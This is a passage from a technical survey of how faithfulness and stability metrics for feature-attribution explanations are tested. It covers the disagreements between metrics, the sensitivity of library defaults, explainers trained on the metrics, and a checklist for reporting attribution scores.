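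The internal consistency check supports this suspicion. A good explanation should have a high AOPC when the highest-ranked pixels are perturbed first and a low one when the lowest-ranked are perturbed first, so the two scores should be negatively correlated. The correlation was positive for every explainer, ranging from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. The model's confidence apparently fell sharply on the same images under both orders. The faithfulness correlation was also at most weakly correlated with AOPC when the highest-ranked pixels were perturbed first, from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient.

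### How the replacement colour and the order change the ranking

When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. The gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition when the average colour was used and beat it when random colours were used. For the same explainer and images, AOPC scores from the two kinds of replacement correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

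Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first roughly reversed the order of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition came top and gradient times input came last, so a map that does not depend on the network beat most of the real explanations. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP can also give negative scores to pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class, and these pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%, gradient times input and SHAP both did better than a random order.

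Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset. They present the results as evidence that these metrics can be unreliable and advise others to repeat the checks on their own models.

They left out a fourth kind of reliability, test-retest, because their explainers and network give the same result every time. Metric scores can still vary between runs if the metrics use random colours or random groups of pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) measured this variation by running Sensitivity-n and its own variant, Seg-Sensitivity-n, 100 times on the same 256 images. Sensitivity-n, which resembles the subset faithfulness correlation, was much noisier than the variant, especially on large photographs. If a metric's scores vary widely between runs, they cannot agree closely with another metric's scores, so repeated runs are a sensible first check.

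### Models with known contributions

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, compared explanations with known contributions. Their method works for logistic regression, whose output probability $P$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + \sum_m w_m x_m.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the class. Because it is a sum, $w_m x_m$ serves as the true score of feature $m$. Naive Bayes was also used. This classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a similar sum. An accurate explainer should recover these scores.

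One study tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 tabular datasets. LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in the model's output.

| | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with true scores, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with true scores, naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
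| Local Lipschitz estimate, naive Bayes | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

LPI was the most accurate explainer by rank correlation, and LIME was the most accurate by Euclidean and cosine similarity, which also compare the sizes of the scores. LIME was the least stable on both models, while SHAP was the most stable and had the lowest rank correlations. Anyone choosing the most stable explainer would therefore have picked the one that was least accurate by rank correlation. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are separate properties.

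The stability figures need some caution. The true scores $w_m x_m$ change with the input, so even a perfect explainer would have a Lipschitz estimate above 0. The neighbours in each estimate were three noisy copies of a record, and they were not very close to it because the noise was as wide as the typical spread of the standardised features.

The same experiment provides a small test of a removal metric. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues replaced the five highest-ranked features with baseline values and recorded the change in the model's output. A good metric should rank the explainers by how well they agree with the true scores. For logistic regression, the metric ranked them LPI, LIME, SHAP, which matched their order by rank correlation with the true scores. For naive Bayes, it ranked SHAP above LIME, although LIME's rank correlation was clearly higher.

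Even these known answers depend on a convention about which feature value counts as zero. Suppose a model's log-odds are $2x + 1$ and $x = 3$, so the "true" score of $x$ is 6. If the developer instead records the feature as $u = x - 2$, the same model becomes $2u + 5$, and the score falls to 2 even though the log-odds are still 7.

Preprocessing often makes such changes, and it had a large effect on the results even though the models' predictive performance hardly changed. In the main comparison, the researchers standardised each numerical feature to a mean of zero. When they scaled the features by their minimum and maximum instead, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15. With a third method, robust scaling, SHAP was the most accurate on all three similarity measures. The finding that LIME is accurate but unstable therefore applies to one choice of preprocessing.

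### Planting small and large disturbances

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics without a known correct attribution, using a tool called MetaQuantus that disturbs either the input image or the network's weights. A good metric's scores should barely change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should become clearly worse after a disruptive one, which changes the class. In the paper's examples, minor noise changes each input value by at most 0.001, while disruptive noise adds as much as 1.

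MetaQuantus makes two checks for each kind of disturbance, minor and disruptive. The first is a statistical test of whether the metric's scores before and after the disturbance have the same distribution. The second is a check on rankings. After a minor disturbance the explainers should keep their ranks, and after a disruptive one each explanation should score worse than before. The overall result is the average of the four checks and runs from 0 to 1.

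The table shows ImageNet results for three explainers. Where there are two figures, one is for disturbances to the input and the other for disturbances to the weights.

| Metric | Overall | Same rank after a minor disturbance | Worse score after a disruptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Pixel-flipping (removal by rank) | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
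| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.43, 0.50 |

After a disturbance too small to change the prediction, the subset faithfulness correlation gave an explainer the same rank as before no more often than expected by chance, which is a third of the time with three explainers. This is strong evidence that, with the settings used, its ranking on a single image was mostly noise.

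The figure of 0.02 for max-sensitivity is weaker evidence against the measure. In about 98% of cases, the explanations were no less stable after the disruption than before. MetaQuantus counts this as a failure, but explanations of a scrambled network, or of a very noisy image, need not be less stable, so max-sensitivity may have measured their stability correctly.

Another weakness of the overall score is its first check, which uses the average p-value of the statistical test under minor disturbances and treats 1 as ideal. When two sets of scores differ only by random noise, the p-value averages about 0.5, so a perfectly resilient but randomly sampled metric would get about 0.5 on this check. All four metrics in the table got between 0.45 and 0.57.

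A worthless metric could also do well on MetaQuantus. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and return the network's confidence in the original class. All explainers would tie before and after a minor disturbance, so their ranks would never change, and the score would fall whenever a disruption changed the predicted class. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that reliability does not imply validity.

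### Planting perfect and random explanations

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity with one explanation that they considered perfect and one that was pure noise. To get the perfect one, they trained a decision tree on synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles. A tree predicts by checking single pixels in sequence, so they could read off which pixels it used. They expected a sensitivity of 0 for this explanation and got 0.000 on both measures.

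The other test used random noise as the explanation and a random number as the prediction. The expected sensitivity was 1, meaning no stability, but the results were 0.011 for max-sensitivity and 0.010 for average sensitivity. The paper concludes that both measures are unreliable because they count only neighbours whose predictions are close to the original, which hides the instability.

The formulas they print don't support this explanation, because they restrict the distance between inputs, not between predictions. The formulas also can't produce such a low value from fresh noise. Two independent noise maps of $N$ pixels, drawn as in the experiment, are typically about $\sqrt{2N}$ apart, or about 14 for 100 pixels. Scaling each map to length 1 would still leave a distance of about 1.4. The near-zero result therefore probably comes from how the experiment generated or normalised the maps,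 and is weak evidence against the measures.

The decision tree test has a different problem. It assumes that a perfect explanation never changes, so an explainer that gave every image the same explanation would have passed. But if a small change to an image sends it down another branch of the tree, a correct explanation should change too. The result of 0.000 shows that this hardly ever happened in the experiment.

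### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that an accurate description of a model should make the model's output predictable. They turn each explanation into a simple predictor and test it on new data.

For SHAP, each feature's curve is built from its scores across many training records. The records are sorted by the feature's value and divided into 20 groups of about equal size, and the average scores of the groups are joined into a curve. For a new record, the predictor adds up the heights of the curves at the record's feature values, plus a constant that sets the overall level. LIME's slopes are first converted to contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its average. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one feature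 is set to a given value, are already curves. Accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in the prediction along a feature, are also curves.

The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the predictor reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than the average output. The method fits only the constant to the model's output, so a clever fitting procedure cannot raise a poor explanation's score.

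A sum of single-feature curves cannot reproduce every model. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the partial dependence curves give the best possible sum. The $R^2$ of that sum, which they call the additive share, is then the highest that any explanation of this form can reach.

The max function shows how this works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best sum of two curves is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12x_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$, which reproduces 80% of the variation in $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The same method gives these scores for the explainers, assuming plenty of data:

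| Explainer | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, absent features averaged over the data | 0.80 |
| Gradient, times the distance from the average | 0.75 |
| Shapley value, absent features set to zero | 0.60 |
| Constant | 0 |

The top row is missing 0.20 because of the model, since no sum of curves could do better. The third row is missing another 0.20 because of the explanation. A single faithfulness score would not separate these two causes. The test also detects the constant explainer, whose flat curves predict the same output for every input.

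This separation depends on the features being independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the max function returns their common value, which the sum $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$ reproduces exactly. The partial dependence curves reproduce only 93%, so the supposed limit is too low. It was also often too low on the study's 13 real datasets, where 48% of the results for the other explainers exceeded the additive share.

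Selbæk and Hammer propose detecting the problem by multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient and checking whether the predictions improve. On synthetic data with independent features, refitting changed the partial dependence result by at most 0.4% for three of the four types of model. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, refitting improved the result by 4% to 59%, depending on the model.

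The average $R^2$ on the real datasets was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Refitting raised LIME's score to 0.76, which means much of its information was present but on the wrong scale. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, however, SHAP was 0.005 behind partial dependence.

The new score agreed moderately with two older faithfulness metrics. When the researchers ranked the four explainers on the same model and data, the new score's average rank correlation was 0.45 with the subset faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. When they pooled results from all models and datasets, the first figure rose to 0.63 and the second fell to 0.12. The fall is unsurprising because infidelity scores are not comparable between models. On the same model and data, the new score's correlation with max-sensitivity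 was close to zero.

### Which metrics notice a damaged explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also damaged the curves by known amounts and checked how often each metric gave the original a better score. They added random noise, measured relative to each curve's variation, or shuffled the curve's values so they no longer matched the right feature values. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | Noise of half the variation | Noise of twice the variation | Shuffled values |
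|---|---|---|---|
| Subset faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |
| $R^2$ of the rebuilt predictor | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |

The subset faithfulness correlation did very well here, although its rankings were close to random in MetaQuantus. Telling an intact explanation from a badly damaged one, as in this test, is easier than ranking three intact ones on a single image. The data here were also tables instead of photographs.

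Max-sensitivity doesn't measure faithfulness, but it did well because both kinds of damage make a smooth curve jagged, which makes the explanation less stable. Flattening the curves instead would have improved the max-sensitivity score while making the explanation less informative.

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity's dependence on the size of the attribution scores, which shuffling preserves. The comparison may also have been unfair to infidelity, since the curves give contributions, whereas infidelity under small random changes to the input tests slopes. Selbæk and Hammer also tested two measures of how concentrated the attribution scores are on a few features. Both usually rated the damaged explanation as better, so a good score on these measures is not evidence of faithfulness.

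### Metrics that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

In these tests, a metric that disagrees with the expected answer has made an error, but Shanklin and colleagues show that faithfulness metrics can also disagree with one another when each is working as intended. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness will rank some pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

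Their proof uses the four-feature model from the earlier comparison of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Consider two attributions, the first of which lists the drops in output from removing each feature alone:

$$\phi^A = (12, 3, 2, 1), \qquad \phi^B = (2, 4, 3, 1).$$

For infidelity, let the evaluator remove one randomly chosen feature. Attribution $A$ predicts all four drops correctly, so its infidelity is 0. Attribution $B$ has errors of 10, 1, 1 and 0, which gives

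$$\frac{10^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2}{4} = 25.5.$$

Lower is better, so $A$ wins easily.

For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the two highest-scoring features. The drop is 19 for $A$, which keeps features 1 and 2, and 13 for $B$, which keeps features 2 and 3, so $B$ does better. Feature 1 contributes a lot when the other three features are present but little when only feature 2 is. The calculation involves no sampling or noise, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement.

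Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices behind every metric of this kind: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbed copies of the input | A predicted drop close to the actual one | Average |
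| Subset faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Larger drops for groups with larger total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large drop | Single comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed in steps | A large drop | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | A small drop | Single comparison |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, give high scores for the same result but use different inputs. The scheme doesn't cover ROAR, which retrains the model instead of only changing its input.

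### Giving reasons for a refused loan

The official guidance on US credit denials says that a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how each factor affected the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a denial notice can justify some choices in the Wells Fargo procedure, which selects reasons by their Shapley values. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so an approved applicant is a natural comparison. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, which favours comparing them with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, although its published illustration uses a profile with favourable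 values on every measure.

The purpose of the notice gives less guidance about factors that act together. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
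|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, which have the largest Shapley values. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

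The factors listed in the notice would depend on the metric. Sufficiency gives the same pair as the Shapley values, missed payments and inquiries, because these two by themselves raise the log-odds by 5.5, more than any other pair. Comprehensiveness gives missed payments with either short history or high credit use, because correcting either pair lowers the log-odds by 7. Ranking factors by their individual effects gives short history and high credit use, although correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4.

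Individual effects don't work in every case either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The max function has the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports comparing an applicant with someone near the approval threshold but doesn't determine how to treat joint effects.

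### Measurement error or an incomplete requirement

One response to conflicting scores is to treat them as faulty measurements of a single quantity, and so to find the most accurate metric or discard all the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which judged some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the faithfulness requirement is incomplete. An explanation is faithful if what it means is true of the model, but a list of words or scores doesn't specify a meaning. Whether the list is faithful has a definite answer only after someone chooses its meaning based on what the explanation is for.

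This account fits the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well, but it doesn't explain every disagreement between metrics. A metric is unsuitable for any purpose if its ranking changes at random after an imperceptible change to the image, or if its score varies widely between runs on the same image. Evaluators should therefore check that a metric gives consistent results before attributing its disagreement with other metrics to a difference in what they measure.

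The two views also lead to different advice about combining several metrics. Averaging them should help if they are noisy measurements of one quantity. But if they test different claims, it is better to report a sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness score separately, because their average tests neither claim. Sarpong and Commey recommend evaluating explainers with a diverse set of metrics and reporting where the results conflict.

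Disagreements caused by the choice of replacement value could be of either kind, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to classify them. For a lender, comparing an applicant with someone who barely qualified answers a different question from comparing them with the average applicant. For a photograph, the average colour and a random colour are usually both meant to erase the same information, so a ranking that depends on the colour looks more like measurement error.

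## How toolkits, benchmarks and new explainers use the measures

Researchers often compute stability and faithfulness scores with a software library. The formulas don't specify every detail, such as how many neighbours to try or what to put in place of a removed pixel, so the library's default settings can affect which explainer scores best.

### Faithfulness and monotonicity in AIX360

AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), IBM's open-source toolkit, has a function that computes the single-feature faithfulness score Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. According to AIX360's *Metrics* page, the function takes a classifier, a row of data, the attribution scores and a baseline value for each feature, which the user must choose because there is no default. It returns the correlation between the scores and the effects of removing the features. The function accepts scores from any explainer,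 and a reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* (2021) cited it to correct a manuscript that had tied the measure to self-explaining models.

The toolkit's other metric, monotonicity, starts from the baseline and restores the features one by one, lowest-scoring first. It returns "True" if the output keeps rising. This test is weak because a wrong attribution can pass it. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the correct attribution $(3, 1)$ produces the outputs 0, 1 and 4. The reversed attribution $(1, 3)$ produces 0, 3 and 4, so it also passes. Neither metric measures stability, and the survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* considers faithfulness and monotonicity too narrow to cover the properties of explanations.

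An example notebook from AIX360 shows how hard these scores are to interpret. It uses LIME to explain a random forest that identifies irises from four measurements. The baseline for each measurement is zero, which no real flower would have. One flower's explanation has a faithfulness of 0.985 out of a possible 1, yet the commentary calls it weak. Over the 30 test flowers, the mean is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.63, and the commentary calls the explanations "fairly good".

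A correlation over four features is very noisy. If the scores and the drops were unrelated and normally distributed, every value from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.58. LIME's mean is well above 0, but at least three of its 30 correlations must have been negative to give a standard deviation of 0.63.

### Default settings in Quantus and other libraries

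Quantus, a Python library by Hedström and colleagues, offers more than 30 metrics. Its first release included the local Lipschitz estimate, according to its page on the Python Package Index. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, and tint, a library for time series, offer similar functions. The table lists some of their defaults.

| Measure | Default settings |
|---|---|
| Single-feature faithfulness correlation, Quantus | One feature at a time, black baseline, rank correlation, logits |
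| Subset faithfulness correlation, Quantus | 100 random groups of 224 features, black baseline |
| Max-sensitivity, Quantus | 200 random neighbours, noise of up to 0.2 per feature, scores not normalised |
| Average sensitivity, Quantus | 200 random neighbours, noise of up to 0.2 per feature, scores not normalised |
| Infidelity, Captum | 10 perturbations, scores not normalised |
| Largest Lipschitz ratio, tint | 10 neighbours within 0.02 |

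These libraries differ from the 2018 work mainly in how they look for unstable explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimisation, while the functions in the table draw neighbours at random and keep the largest or average change. Captum and BEExAI, a benchmark for explainers, use max-sensitivity instead of a Lipschitz ratio because the ratio can be unbounded.

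Some defaults suit only one kind of data. A group of 224 features is 0.4% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph but 29% of those in an MNIST digit, and a table with 14 columns has too few features to form one. Removing one pixel at a time from the photograph takes 50,176 runs of the network. The single-feature measure in Quantus is described in terms of probability drops but uses logits by default.

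Libraries also need a rule for cases the formula doesn't cover. If no removal changes the output, the correlation is undefined. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, sets it to zero in that case, so the failed test counts the same in an average as an uninformative explanation.

*OpenXAI*, the benchmark for tabular models, replaces the 2018 pair with later measures. It measures faithfulness with PGI and PGU, which add noise to important and unimportant features respectively. It measures stability with the three relative measures by Agarwal and colleagues, which also take the largest ratio over random neighbours.

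### How settings change a score

Settings vary even within one library. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb* computes max-sensitivity with 10 neighbours instead of the default 200, noise of up to 0.1 instead of 0.2, and normalised absolute scores instead of raw ones. Each change can alter the result.

Adding noise of up to 0.1 to each input doesn't change the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.2, 1.0)$, because $x_2$ never exceeds $x_1$. With noise of up to 0.2, $x_2$ is larger in an eighth of the neighbours, and there the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. Rare instability takes more neighbours to detect. If a change affects only 1% of the neighbourhood, a random sample of ten neighbours usually doesn't include it, while a sample of 200 leaves it out only 13% of the time.

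Taking absolute values can hide a reversal. If an attribution changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, the absolute values are $(1, 1)$ both times, so the measured change is 0. It can also make a correct explanation score worse. Suppose removing each of three features lowers the output by 2, −3 and 1 respectively, and the attribution gives exactly these scores. The rank correlation between the two is 1, but it falls to −0.5 with the absolute values 2, 3 and 1.

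The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse which feature appears to matter more. For example, a two-class network might output a logit of 5 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.993. Removing feature A lowers the first logit to 4, while removing feature B raises the second to 4. The predicted class's logit drops by 1 without A and 0 without B, but its probability drops by 0.011 without A and 0.262 without B.

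Infidelity also has a setting for the type of score, because its formula expects slopes and many explainers return contributions. In Captum, the user specifies which type the scores are. For $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of zero, the slope is 3 and the contribution is 6. If the evaluator lowers $x$ by 0.2, the output drops by $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If the evaluator mistakes the contribution for a slope, the predicted drop is $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, and a correct explanation gets a squared error of $(1.2 - 0.6)^2 = 0.36$.

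The baseline value, which replaces the removed pixels, affects the size of an explainer's lead as well as its rank. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) tests three explainers of a ConvNeXt image classifier with different baselines. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
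|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |

The three explainers rank in the same order in every row, but Ra-NEM leads RISE by 0.199 with zero and by only 0.063 with blur. Tomsett and colleagues found that the order could change, so a consistent order among three explainers on one network is weak evidence that rankings are generally stable.

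Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the choice of perturbation function, normalisation, and signed or absolute scores usually has a large effect. They recommend including a random explanation as a control. Quantus also has an option, shown in its *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions.ipynb*, to return no stability score when the noise changes the prediction. Bhatt and colleagues similarly exclude neighbours whose predictions differ from the original input's.

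### Several metrics on the same explanations

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) used Quantus to compare explanations of 1,000 ImageNet photographs on several measures. The paper's method, the soft pullback, modifies the gradient calculation to let part of the signal through inactive ReLU units, where the ordinary gradient blocks all of it. The table gives some of the means for ResNet50, with standard deviations in brackets for the correlation.

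| Explainer | Infidelity (lower is better) | Subset faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.241 (0.36) | 0.952 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.389 (0.37) | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.331 (0.40) | 0.639 |
| Smoothed pullback | 8.1 | 0.326 (0.39) | 0.220 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.244 (0.38) | 0.788 |

Smoothed pullback has about an eighth of SmoothGrad's infidelity, yet the two have almost the same correlation. This may be because infidelity, unlike the correlation, penalises scores of the wrong overall size.

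The standard deviations of the correlation are larger than any difference between the means, so the explainer that is better on average may be worse on many photographs. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore compared explainers image by image and calculated confidence intervals for the mean difference. Across three networks, replacing gradients with pullbacks clearly improved the score in 46 of 60 comparisons and clearly worsened it in seven. Infidelity improved in all 12 of its comparisons and max-sensitivity in 11 of 12, but results on the correlation measures were mixed.

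They also changed some of Quantus's defaults. For the subset correlation, they removed patches instead of scattered pixels, which suits photographs better. Their 0.389 therefore isn't comparable with a score from a paper that kept the defaults, even if both papers cite the same library and metric.

### Training an explainer on ten faithfulness metrics

Developers can also use the measures as targets when they build an explainer. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce attributions that do well on ten faithfulness metrics, including the 2018 score, the subset correlation, and the insertion and deletion areas.

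They begin by running existing explainers on many inputs, using 14 explainers for images. They delete near-duplicates and discard any explanation that falls below a threshold on any of the ten metrics. The new network first learns to imitate the surviving explanations. Training then gradually shifts toward making the summed scores of feature groups correlate highly with the effects of removing those groups. The trained network is fast because it produces an attribution from the input alone, without running the model it explains. But if a developer later updates the model, the explanations stay the same until someone retrains the network.

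Guo and colleagues argue that an attribution with the best possible score on all ten metrics could stand in for the missing correct answer. They prove that an attribution is optimal on every metric if ranking all groups of features by total attribution score gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of their removal on the model's output. The theorem assumes that such an attribution exists, but for many models none does.

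For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$ at $(1.01, 1.00, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, gives conflicting rankings of the second and third features. Removing the third alone lowers the output by 0.1 and removing the second alone does not change it, so the third needs a higher score. But removing the first and second together lowers the output by 1.01, and removing the first and third together lowers it by only 0.11, so the second needs a higher score. The network can only learn a compromise. Infidelity is also redefined as a correlation, which removes its penalty for scores of the wrong size.

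Guo and colleagues ranked the explainers on each metric for 12 combinations of model and dataset, then averaged the ranks within each combination. DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten combinations and tied for best in the other two. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 10 samples per explanation, so their poor ranks may largely reflect sampling noise.

A method can also rank well but score poorly. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, DeepFaith came first with an average rank of 4.4, but its subset faithfulness correlation was only 0.026, which is close to zero. On a small table of health data, the same correlation was 0.788. Guo and colleagues tested DeepFaith on inputs it had not trained on, which shows that it generalises to new inputs. But they used the same ten metrics to filter its training data and to compute its final scores, so the experiment gives little evidence of how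 well it would do on other metrics.

### Optimising the insertion and deletion curves

Møller and colleagues optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly. In their method, Ra-NEM, a second network uses the classifier's internal representations to score each pixel, and the classifier stays unchanged.

Calculating the whole insertion curve at every training step would be too slow, so the method picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise. It then adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the predicted class. Selecting exactly $k$ pixels has no useful derivative, so the method adds random noise to the scores before sorting them and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off to calculate the adjustments.

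A single ranking gives the best group of pixels at every size only if each best group contains all the smaller best groups. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many models. For example, for $f(x) = \max(x_1,\, 2\min(x_2, x_3))$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the best single feature is $x_1$, with an output of 1, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, with an output of 2. Restoring $x_1$ first produces the outputs 1, 1 and 2, and restoring it last produces 0, 2 and 2. Both orders have the same average output, although they place $x_1$ at opposite ends of the ranking.

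Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 for the insertion area minus the deletion area across four image classifiers, and RISE averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. It took 0.004 seconds per explanation, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

A high score is less surprising once an explainer has trained on the measure. Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM trained with three kinds of replacement and random values of $k$, which makes it harder to exploit one particular setting. They also report three further checks:

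- On ResNet50, changing the predicted class required removing 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order and 24% in RISE's.
- Its average sensitivity was 0.152, the best of the methods tested.
- When they randomised the classifier's weights, the new explanations had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones.

These checks provide limited support. Finding the smallest removal that changes the class is very close to the deletion test on which Ra-NEM was trained. Average sensitivity measures stability, and a constant explainer would also pass that check. The randomisation check confirms that the explanations depend on the classifier, but scrambling the representations that the second network reads should change its output whether or not its explanations are faithful. The evidence shows that Ra-NEM is good at finding pixels that preserve the prediction in new photographs, but not that the sizes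 of its scores are meaningful. Møller and colleagues state that only the order of the scores is meaningful.

An explainer designed to optimize a metric may score well for other reasons. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines DiffIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that steers its paths with a reward learned from the metric used to test it. In DiffIG's published results, the method kept 96–99% of its best score without steering, so most of the benefit apparently came from averaging over many paths. Kavak and Wachinger got better results without an image generator by averaging over straight paths from images of random noise. Their method ranked first among 15 on seven of nine metrics and second on the other two.

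### Withholding predictions that come with poor explanations

Quality scores can also determine whether a user sees a prediction. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose REX, which withholds both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation seems poor. REX is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise good explanations from their attribution scores and their measured faithfulness and stability. Stability here is how much the explanations of one prediction can differ, not how much they change between neighbouring inputs.

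In tests on five datasets, an explanation counted as good only if it was in neither the least faithful 10% nor the least stable 10%, and agreed with medical guidelines or other expectations about which features should matter. REX's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random good explanation above a random poor one, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. The model's confidence was a much worse guide. On data about sleep, its AUC was 0.24, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

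Rejecting explanations on a single criterion was less effective than using REX. On the sleep data, REX had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for a version trained only on agreement with expectations, 0.67 for faithfulness and 0.57 for stability. REX had some built-in advantage, because the labels required all three criteria and REX received two of the measurements used to produce them.

The user study avoids this circularity. Stradiotti and colleagues showed football fans 1,050 shots, each with a model's estimate of the chance of scoring and a Kernel SHAP explanation, and asked how much they agreed with the explanation. REX predicted which explanations people would rate poorly with an AUC of 0.64, against 0.53 for the best competing method. These ratings measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the wrong features would also get poor ratings. REX should withhold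 the prediction from the user in that case, but an engineer would still need to see the explanation because it could reveal the fault.

### What a reader needs to interpret a score

Sarpong and Commey end their July 2026 survey with a checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It asks researchers to report:

1. the model and the output it explains, such as a logit or a probability
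2. what counts as a feature, and any changes to the scores, such as taking absolute values
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the perturbations are distributed
5. the path or the sampling plan
6. which axioms the explainer satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
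9. at least one faithfulness score and one stability score
10. the known weaknesses that apply in this setting

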